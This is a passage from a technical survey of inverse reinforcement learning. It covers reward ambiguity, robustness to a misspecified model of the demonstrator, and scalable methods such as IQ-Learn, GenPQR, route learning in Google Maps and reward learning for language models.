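- The driver gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and looks no further ahead than the next action.
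- The driver gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy. Each of these explanations adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is nearly as short as possible. The second uses the same reward that Lazzati and Metelli's averaging produces for an exactly optimal demonstrator.

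A reversed explanation is more worrying. It flips the sign of the correct reward and changes the correct planner to treat every reward as its negative. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer, but a machine that optimised the flipped reward would work against the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is less secure, and they present it as a conjecture. If people have goals and plan for them, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those goals, and the sensible explanation would be about as short as the others. Even then, simplicity would barely favour it, and the reversed explanation would be just as short.

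People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and still hope that a minimal set would let a learner infer the rest from data. In the shortcut example, it would be enough to know what the driver believes about the road and to assume that the driver usually takes the option they think is better. Together, these would rule out the reversed explanation and the indifferent driver.

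The softmax rule is one such assumption about how the demonstrator behaves. Shah and colleagues pioneered learning the behavioural model from data in 2019, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical difficulties.

### How much error each behavioural model tolerates

No assumption about people will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know how much error is tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines this formally. Let f be the behavioural model the learner assumes and g the one the demonstrator follows, each mapping a reward to a policy. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever this equation holds. The definition also requires that the learner recover an equivalent reward when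 f is correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each behavioural model tolerates under each definition. Boltzmann rationality is the softmax rule that Ramachandran and Amir used.

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
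|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | No guarantee even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, provided the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Wrong amount of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong amount of randomness, and others that are hard to describe | Wrong amount of randomness |

In the two-route example, if a driver takes the fast route more than half the time, a Boltzmann learner infers that delay is bad, whatever the driver's reasons for sometimes taking the slow route. It will therefore choose the right route, but it may be wrong about how strongly the driver dislikes delay.

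Causal entropy tolerates less misspecification because it allows demonstrators to choose a worse action most of the time. Suppose one action leads to a single option worth 1, and another leads to a choice of five options worth 0.5 each. Under causal entropy, the second action is worth 0.5 + ln 5 ≈ 2.1, so the demonstrator takes it more often, although the first has the higher reward. A learner that assumes this model therefore cannot treat the most frequent action as the best one.

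None of the three models is robust to a wrong transition function, or to a wrong discount factor if actions affect the next state. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the discount factor result, since designers often choose the value somewhat arbitrarily. They expected nearly correct values to give nearly correct rewards, but they could not test this with their definition, which only classifies rewards as equivalent or not.

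### Why nearly correct dynamics are not enough

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. They proved that any error in the transition function, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. So can any error in the discount factor, again provided that actions affect the next state.

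In the shortcut example, this can happen if the learner believes that the road is clear 39% of the time instead of 40%, and does not know the reward for either outcome. A reward of 1,000 for a clear run and a penalty of about 643 for a blocked one would make the shortcut worth 390 − 392 = −2, which fits the driver's behaviour perfectly. At the true 40%, however, these rewards make it worth about +14, so a car that later learned the correct figure would take the shortcut every time.

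A similar construction works for the discount factor. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state that gives no reward on leaving, while action b gives no reward then or later. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could add 900 to the reward for a and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving the next state without changing the total value of a, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If the true factor is 0.91, these changes add up to −10, which outweighs the original reward of 1 and makes a look worse than b.

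The learned rewards in these examples are enormous, and the theorems depend on rewards being allowed to be this large. The learner may return any reward that fits, including one with a huge adjustment that cancels under the assumed dynamics. Under the true dynamics, a tiny part of the adjustment remains, and it can be large enough to outweigh the real preferences. If the learner in the shortcut example knows that a clear run has a reward of 10, it only has to infer the reward for a blocked road. A learner that believes the probability is 39% then infers −9.7 instead of −10, which is a harmless error.

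Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem. For instance, if the reward is zero for all but one transition, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal. But the restricted set has to contain the true reward, and it won't if the designer has left out an important feature.

Their distance also makes the results look worse than some other measures would. For each of the two rewards being compared, they consider all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing an action's average reward. They pick the smallest of these and scale it to length 1. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two scaled rewards. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They describe rewards at a distance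 of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, although the angle between them is 60 degrees.

Because of the scaling, the distance ignores how strong a preference is. In the two-route example, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 on delay are the maximum distance of 1 apart. But the first driver takes the fast route 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%, so no one could tell them apart from a realistic number of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate proved that, for this reason, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can cause very large errors in the reward under any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward. By contrast, for the driver who takes the fast route 80% of the time, recording 79% by mistake changes the weight only from 1.39 to 1.32. The theorem matters when a demonstrator is close to indifferent and someone needs to know what they prefer.

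### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by measuring error differently. They measure error in the reward as the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters θ, and error in the behavioural model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the assumed ones.

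If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who behaves arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet whose reward the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low actions earn more reward. The learner sees one action, say 0.9, and infers that θ is close to 1. But if θ is below 0.001, the demonstrator is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in a tiny interval around 0.9. The interval can be so narrow that this deviation hardly changes the demonstrator's overall behaviour, but it makes 0.9 their most likely action when θ is almost 0. Hong and colleagues consider such demonstrators unlikely in practice, because the deviation has to coincide exactly with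 the recorded actions.

Their positive result excludes these cases. It assumes that the demonstrations would identify a unique reward if the learner had the right model, and that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c as θ changes. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies.

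The divergence counts only in states that the demonstrator visits, and only for the true reward, so errors elsewhere do no harm. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error itself by about 30%. In the two-route example, if the weight can range from −3 to 3, c is about 0.045 and the factor 2/c is about 44. The factor grows quickly as the range widens.

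Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for a demonstrator with false beliefs about the dynamics. With A actions and rewards of at most Rmax, the divergence is at most 2A·Rmax/(1−γ)² times the largest error in the believed probabilities, summed over next states. For four actions, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 800. If the demonstrator's estimate of whether a road is clear or blocked is off by one percentage point, the summed error is 0.02 and the bound is 16, which is too loose to be useful in practice. A similar bound covers demonstrators who are more short-sighted than the learner assumes.

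The experiments are more informative about the size of the errors. In three small gridworlds, the learner had to infer how much the demonstrator valued a distant goal compared with a nearby stopping point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or gave too little weight to later rewards. The error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence, without sudden jumps. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from simulated demonstrators that misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

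Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play located the pad inaccurately. The inferred location improved steadily as the team blended more of the human policy into the assumed model, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

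This is useful evidence from real people, but the test was favourable. The learner had to infer only one number, so the huge cancelling rewards in Skalse and Abate's theorems could not arise. The blended models also moved straight towards the human policy, whereas a researcher who improves a model of human behaviour may correct one bias and miss another.

Skalse and Abate object that rewards can be close in their parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders, and that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward. Hong and colleagues accept the second point and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They also concede that some new environments would magnify even a small error in the reward, so they prove nothing about performance after transfer. The two sets of theorems are compatible. A designer with a few well-chosen features is closer to the conditions of Hong and colleagues,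 while one who trains a neural network on transitions is closer to those of Skalse and Abate.

### Training against an opponent

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies an expert whose dynamics differ from the learner's, such as someone driving a car with different brakes. The learner is given its own dynamics but not the expert's, and uses maximum causal entropy to match how often the expert visited each state.

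Their example has one good state, worth 1 per step, and one bad state, worth −1. The expert's best action reaches the good state 90% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time, and the only other action always leads to the bad state. In the learner's environment, the best action always reaches the good state, so the learner has to choose the bad state deliberately 10% of the time to match the expert's visits. With γ = 0.9, its return is 7.2, compared with 9 if it always took the best action.

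Viano and colleagues proved that if rewards are at most Rmax in size, such a mismatch lowers the learner's return by at most dγRmax/(1−γ)². Here d is the sum, over next states, of the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. In the example, d is 0.2 and the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8.

Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent who takes control with probability 1 − α at each step and makes the worst available move:

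1. Compute how often the learner and opponent together visit each state.
2. Adjust the reward so that these visits move closer to the expert's.
3. Find the best policies for both players under the new reward, and return to step 1.

With α = 0.9 in the example, the opponent goes to the bad state 10% of the time. This accounts for the expert's slips, so the learner can always choose the good state and lose nothing. In general, the robust method has a weaker guarantee than the standard one, because the opponent may cause its own errors.

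In tests on four gridworlds and a version of objectworld, the standard method got steadily worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method stayed closer to the ideal. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse. The main plots show the robust method with the best of four values of α, which a designer could not have picked this way without the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to half the estimated value of d, and found that an opponent that was too weak did more harm than one that was too strong. The mismatch in these tests was random noise, which an opponent can imitate fairly well, so the results are weaker evidence about systematic differences, such as brakes that always pull to the left.

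### Inferring what the demonstrator believes

If the demonstrator is mistaken about the dynamics, the learner can try to infer the mistake, but behaviour alone does not contain enough information to do so. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when an analyst must infer the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor together. In the earlier example with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,081 unknowns, even after fixing one reward in each state, while the policy supplies only 80 numbers. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In the shortcut example, that assumption would be right for the first driver and wrong for the one who misjudged the road.

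Another way is to infer a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks where the reward is known, then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) does this by finding the dynamics under which the person's choices would have been nearly optimal. Recorded transitions cannot reveal the person's beliefs because they show what the actions really did. For example, if the shortcut is known to give a reward of either 10 or −10, and the driver is seen to value it 3 units below the safe route, the learner can solve 10p − 10(1 − p) − 1 = −3 to find that the driver believes the chance of getting 10 is p = 40%. It can then use that estimate on trips where the rewards are unknown.

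The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same and that the learner knows the real dynamics or can learn them separately. The first assumption is plausible for someone who has had some practice operating a robot remotely but still finds the controls unintuitive. It is not plausible for a beginner whose beliefs change with every attempt. Rawat and Rust describe a similar case in professional tennis, where economists inferred what servers believe about the effect of serving in each direction. They could do this because they treated the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and limited the form of those beliefs.

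*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) estimates both the reward and the beliefs of agents who see only part of their surroundings. It first trains a family of optimal controllers for many combinations of rewards and assumed dynamics, then searches for the combination that best explains the recorded behaviour. It recovered the true values for a simulated agent, but that agent belonged to the family the method searches, so the test does not show how well the method would work on a person whose beliefs take some other form.

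Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that a learner can infer the reward more accurately from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal one if it knows how the demonstrator is irrational.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues rely only on stated limits to how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and do not model the demonstrators' mistakes. Among the rewards that satisfy all these limits, they choose one that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a policy known to be much worse, such as random actions. This excludes the constant reward, under which the gap would be zero.

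They proved that the remaining rewards come close to making the ideal policy optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally and the stated limits are small. A second theorem requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit rules it out, but no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal.

The second theorem matters when each demonstrator knows a different part of the task. Kim and colleagues tested this case on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that offered detours. Each demonstrator knew how to handle only one portal and ignored the rest. As a result, 19 out of 20 demonstrators handle any given portal wrongly, and a maximum entropy learner learns their mistake because it fits the pooled behaviour.

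The table shows how far the ideal policy for each learned reward fell short of optimal, where 0 is best. In the first two rows, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the one before, and the twentieth knew them all.

| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled, Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
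| One portal each, Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

This measure has a weakness, because a constant reward would score a perfect 0. In a second experiment, which used a different measure, five simulated demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling software tools, but each knew how to use only one of the five tools. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on these demonstrations and checked how often it scored the ideal answer above one with at most a single mistake. The new method averaged 70%, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score.

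The method still depends on the stated limits. A limit that is too strict may rule out the true reward, and if all the limits are very loose, almost any reward remains possible. The gridworld experiments used 0.1 for everyone. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching performance on validation data, but the designer then needs a way to judge performance without knowing the reward.

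## Reducing the cost of repeated planning, from 2021

The learner usually has to plan again after a reward is corrected, and this is hardest when it can only search by trial and error.

Suppose an agent makes 20 left-or-right choices in a row, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences earns a reward. The agent can't tell whether it is getting closer to that sequence, so it may have to try most of them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved that standard methods can face problems this hard, needing on the order of |A|^T interactions with the environment, for |A| actions and T steps, just to come within half the maximum return of the expert. The demonstrations contain the rewarding sequence, but the inner loop doesn't use them and starts its search over whenever the reward changes.

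### Learning values instead of rewards

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the inner loop by changing what the learner adjusts. Maximum causal entropy looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's return is as high as possible compared with the best achievable total of return and entropy. Computing that best total requires planning, because the learner starts with a reward and has to solve the soft Bellman equations for the action values Q. Going in the other direction requires no solving. Any Q gives V and the policy π directly, and rearranging the first soft Bellman equation gives the reward:

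r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′).

Each Q gives exactly one reward, and π is already the soft-optimal policy for it. The best achievable total is the average of V over starting states. The learner can therefore search over Q directly and maximise

J(Q) = E_demo[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E[ V(s₀) ] − E_demo[ Σ γᵗ ψ(r(sₜ,aₜ)) ],

where ψ is a penalty on large rewards, such as a multiple of r². If Q is a table with one free number for each state and action, this objective has a single peak. The learner doesn't need to know P, because it can use the next states in recorded transitions.

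Kang shows that without the penalty ψ, IQ-Learn fits the demonstrator's actions as behavioural cloning does. Along the demonstrator's trajectories, the terms V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) add up to V(s₀), so the first two parts of J reduce to the average of Σ γᵗ(Q − V), which is the log-probability of the recorded actions. The dynamics therefore affect the answer only through the penalty.

In the two-route example, a very small penalty gives the earlier difference of 1.39 between the routes. With a penalty of half the squared reward, the difference falls to 0.75, and the learned policy takes the fast route 68% of the time instead of 80%. The penalty also determines how the reward is spread over time, which can make the learned reward depend on the dynamics. In the earlier example, a person chooses between action a, worth 1 and leading to X, and action b, worth 0 and leading to Y, then leaves for no reward.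 If this person is soft-optimal and the penalty on squared rewards is very small, IQ-Learn splits each total evenly between the choice and the departure, assigning about 0.13 each to a and to leaving X, and about −0.37 each to b and to leaving Y. The totals still differ by 1, so the reward fits the person's behavior. If the destinations are swapped, however, both actions total −0.23 and the learner is indifferent between them, although a is still worth 1 more.

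Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents straightforward transfer. Kang writes that the penalty selects among rewards that fit equally well and gives no evidence about which one is true. Swamy and colleagues add that these methods use samples to learn the dynamics as part of Q, only to subtract them again. They also doubt that such methods would give consistent rewards for demonstrations pooled from environments with different dynamics.

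IQ-Learn worked very well for imitation. From one demonstration of Humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator, 233 for generative adversarial imitation learning and 645 for the best of the other methods tested. On the easier Hopper task, all the methods came within about 8% of the demonstrator. With 20 demonstrations of the video game Space Invaders, IQ-Learn matched the expert after about 300,000 steps, while comparable reinforcement learning from the game's real score takes over a million. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in one experimental setup, and their main recommendation was also to consider non-adversarial methods.

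On Hopper, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, which is impressive but says little about transfer.

### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues still search over rewards and policies, but make the search easier by starting the agent in states from the demonstrations. In the example with 20 choices, the agent can start just before the last choice on the expert's route, where two attempts are enough to find the right direction. It can then start one choice earlier, and so on back to the beginning. This takes about 40 attempts in total, instead of up to a million.

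One of their algorithms works backwards in this way and trains a separate policy for each step. Another starts from random points in the demonstrations and trains a single policy. The true reward is unknown, so both compare the learner with the expert under whichever candidate reward separates them most. The number of interactions per training round grows with T³|A|²/ε², where ε is the permitted error, instead of exponentially with T.

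The drawback is that errors can compound. The learner practises from states that the expert visited, so an early mistake may take it somewhere it has hardly trained, and it may then do badly for the rest of the episode. Swamy and colleagues proved that an average training error of ε can reduce the return by up to εT², and that this limit is tight. The loss from standard inverse reinforcement learning grows only with εT. For an episode of 1,000 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 0.0001 allows a loss of 100 with the faster method and 0.1 with the standard one.

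Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic worst case and needs no simulator, but it does not distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Suppose a road has three lanes, only the bottom one is bad, and the expert always drives in the middle. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes drifts down a lane, a cloned first step still goes straight, and the car may end up in the bottom lane. A learner that runs its own later policies learns to move up first, so that the drift only takes the car back to the middle.

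For practical use, Swamy and colleagues propose FILTER, which starts the learner from an expert state with probability α and from the ordinary starting point otherwise. Its loss is guaranteed not to exceed the smaller of the two bounds, each with its own training error, but they could not prove that mixing the starting points keeps both errors small. They tested it on simulated walking robots and large mazes, with 25 demonstrations per task. Cloning would otherwise have matched the expert on the walking tasks, so they made these harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones. FILTER learned faster than a well-tuned standard method on four of the five tasks. The best α was 0.5 for walking, where the learner also has to get up to speed, and 1 for the mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty.

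A simulator can usually be reset to any state, but a real robot cannot be started in mid-stride. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) approximates such resets by running a cloned policy first and then handing control to the learner. This gave no observable benefit on Humanoid, where the cloned policy was poor. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests adding the expert's trajectories, labelled with high rewards, to the stored experience the learner trains on. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) does something similar, and also uses the expert's next action when estimating values. It reports much faster learning on the MuJoCo tasks.

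### Recovering the reward by classification and regression

An analyst with only logs cannot restart anything, but may not need to search for a policy at all. The demonstrator's policy is already in the data, and once it is known, the fitting rewards differ only by shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this to replace the inner loop with standard prediction tools. Its method, GenPQR, first needs a normalisation that selects one of the fitting rewards. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ and fixes its average reward in each state,

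Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s,a) = g(s).

If μ always takes one action, this is the usual anchor. If μ takes every action equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. The steps are then as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the recorded action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π(a | s).
2. Set Q to zero everywhere.
3. For each recorded transition from s to s′, compute the target log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′,a′), where the sum is over the next actions a′.
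4. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression, and return to step 3 until Q settles.
5. Calculate the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q(s,b) + g(s), where the sum is over all actions b.

Steps 3 and 4 evaluate a fixed policy without looking for a better one, so the equation is linear in Q and the analyst solves it only once. In the example with a and b, using b and the act of leaving as anchors, the steps give a reward of 1 for a, the same as the earlier anchor calculation.

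The logs need examples of every action that μ takes, including any the demonstrator rarely chose, and they must cover the states where μ would spend its time in the long run. If the anchor in a maintenance study is to keep an old engine running, the regressions have to predict what happens to engines that are never replaced, and a careful mechanic's logs contain very few of those. The proof also requires μ's long-run states to include all the states that follow recorded actions. Taken literally, this excludes the anchor in Rust's bus study, because someone who always replaced the engine would never see the worn engines that are in the logs.

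Errors in the classifier can grow by a factor of 1/(1−γ), and the bound also contains 1/√p, where p is the probability of the rarest action. Reducing that probability from 10% to 0.1% makes that term ten times larger.

In simulations, GenPQR estimated rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies more heavily on examples of the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, GenPQR's mean squared error in the reward was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The environment had deterministic transitions. The anchor's true reward was also zero, matching the normalisation, so the tests do not show how well either method performs when the normalisation is wrong.

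The paper also proves that the regressions are often unnecessary. If the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, log π ranks any two policies correctly and gives the right difference between their values. The analyst needs the normalised reward only to plan under new dynamics or a new discount factor, or to interpret the reward itself.

Kang describes a related method that fits Q in one stage. Its loss combines the log-probability of the recorded actions, which determines the differences in Q between actions in each state, with the squared error in the soft Bellman equation at the anchor action, which determines the level of Q. When transitions are random, squaring an error estimated from the one next state recorded for each action taken adds γ² times the variance of V(s′). Minimising the total would favour values that vary little between next states, whether or not the true values do.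 The method therefore learns a second function to estimate this variance and subtracts it.

### Implementation choices in adversarial imitation

Adversarial methods also reduce the computation in the inner loop, by improving the policy only a little after each change to the discriminator. By 2021 there were many variants, but researchers had rarely compared them under equal conditions. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. They scored each agent by its average true reward during training, so the scores favour settings that help agents learn quickly.

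Rescaling observations to a standard range often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Algorithms that reuse old experience needed far fewer environment samples than one that mostly learns from fresh trajectories. Discriminators generally needed regularisation, which limits overfitting, only on the harder tasks. On those tasks, ordinary techniques such as dropout did nearly as well as those designed for adversarial training.

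The study also confirmed that an always-positive reward can produce apparent imitation just by encouraging longer episodes. On tasks where episodes end early if the robot falls or drops something, the positive reward formula from generative adversarial imitation learning did much better than the alternatives. Its advantage disappeared when the experimenters added an explicit state for finished episodes, which let the agent learn the value of ending early.

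Orsini and colleagues found very small gains from replaying expert data, and on Humanoid even one expert transition for every 256 of the agent's own significantly hurt performance. This conflicts with the faster learning reported in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*. Orsini and colleagues suspect that replay helps mainly when rewards are rare, whereas a discriminator gives a reward at every step. They also suspect that the discriminator may give the expert's transitions rewards that are too high.

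The most troubling result for the rest of the field came from comparing demonstrations by people and by trained agents on two tasks, in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail.

| Choice | Demonstrations by trained agents | Demonstrations by people |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Generative adversarial imitation learning |
| Showing actions to the discriminator | Usually helped | Hurt |
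| Regularising the discriminator | Helped less | Helped more |

People pause to think, solve a task in several ways and don't always succeed. But part of the disagreement may come from the setup. The people decided when to stop, while the agents had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so the agents could not have matched the human recordings perfectly. Two tasks are too few to establish which settings suit human data, but they are enough to cast doubt on rankings based only on synthetic demonstrations, as most of the rankings in this section are.

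The study measured imitation but not the quality of the learned reward. For example, it found that the shaping term in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning made little difference to performance, but the researchers did not test transfer, which the term was meant to help with.

### Route planning in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, had plenty of human demonstrations but had to plan over a road network of about 200 million states. They did not use IQ-Learn because the action values it learns depend on the destination. A table of these values needs a number for every combination of road, turn and destination, while a table of rewards needs only one for each road and turn. Google can also calculate the rewards once, store them and answer each route request with a fast search.

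The method keeps the inner loop but makes most of it fast. For each trip, it first uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the best route from every road to the destination. It then improves the values from this search with H sweeps of the soft Bellman equations. The resulting model of the driver chooses turns with some randomness for the next H steps and follows the single best route after that.

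The horizon H connects three older objectives. With H = 0, the driver always follows the best route, as in maximum margin planning. With H = 1, the driver chooses the next turn by the softmax rule and assumes they will follow the best route afterwards, as in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. With no limit on H, the driver weighs all possible routes, as in maximum entropy IRL. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider alternatives only for the next part of a trip and approximate the rest.

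The team also changed the map, merging each road that had only one exit with the road that followed and splitting the busiest junctions. This made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on the routes. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

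They compared a linear reward with 3,900 parameters in total, a neural network reward with 144,000, and a reward with a separate parameter for every road, 360 million in all. The table shows the percentage of car trips in nine cities for which the predicted route matched the driver's exactly.

| Reward | Maximum margin | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | Horizon of H steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
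| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| One parameter per road | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network plus one parameter per road | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The fastest route matched 40.3% of trips, or 42.7% with penalties that engineers had tuned by hand. The form of the reward mattered more than the objective. Adding a parameter for every road to the neural network raised the match rate by about 4 points with each of the three probabilistic objectives, while switching between those objectives changed it by less than a point. In the last row, the new method beat maximum entropy by only 0.2 points, and the researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.122.

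The neural network alone did little better than the linear reward, so the missing information was mostly about particular roads rather than combinations of general features. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that road, which cancelled the error but cannot help on any other road. Rewards with only per-road parameters picked the best route more often than linear rewards did, but they also gave the recorded routes far lower probabilities.

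Worldwide, the final model exactly matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned penalties. This is the 16% improvement that Barnes and colleagues report. The 24% improvement is for motorcycles and other two-wheelers, in the nine cities only. Exact matching is a strict test, since one different turn counts as a failure. The improvement for cars was smaller when measured by how much the predicted and actual routes overlapped, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

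All the trips came from people using the app's navigation. Some were probably following its suggestions, so the demonstrations may partly reflect how the old system chose routes.

### Language models

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The dynamics are therefore known exactly and involve no chance. Starting from an expert's state is also easy, since it only means continuing a partly written answer.

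Trying out a policy still takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate whole answers. Developers usually avoid this with supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to predict each token of the demonstrated answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning as the same maximum likelihood problem with the added condition that the policy is optimal for some reward in a chosen class. Meeting this condition requires the inner loop of policy optimisation again.

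Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided it by rewriting IQ-Learn for text. For each token a in a demonstrated answer, the training loss is

−log π(a | s) + λ( V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′) )².

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the reward that the model's values imply for the token, so the second term penalizes large rewards. Because s′ is certain, squaring adds no spurious variance. With λ = 0, only the first term remains. Training needs no generated text at any value of λ.

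*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, without discounting, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective, so fine-tuning already learns an implicit reward for every token. This agrees with Kang's analysis of the objective without its penalty. Any gain that Wulfmeier and colleagues found over supervised fine-tuning should therefore come mainly from the penalty, not from describing the problem as inverse reinforcement learning.

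They fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as summarisation and school mathematics. The new loss did as well as supervised fine-tuning or slightly better, with the clearest gains in mathematics, and produced more varied answers. Variety helps when people compare several answers in a later stage of training. Adding an entropy bonus to supervised fine-tuning also increased variety, but made the answers considerably worse.

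*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learns an explicit reward for whole answers. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these features to distinguish demonstrated answers from the model's own, and its score becomes the reward. As the model improves, the classifier trains again on the new answers. This is adversarial imitation with a discriminator small enough to need little computation, but the model still has to generate answers throughout training.

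The demonstrations were answers written by GPT-5.1 for adults or children, and the learner was a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
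| Supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | – |
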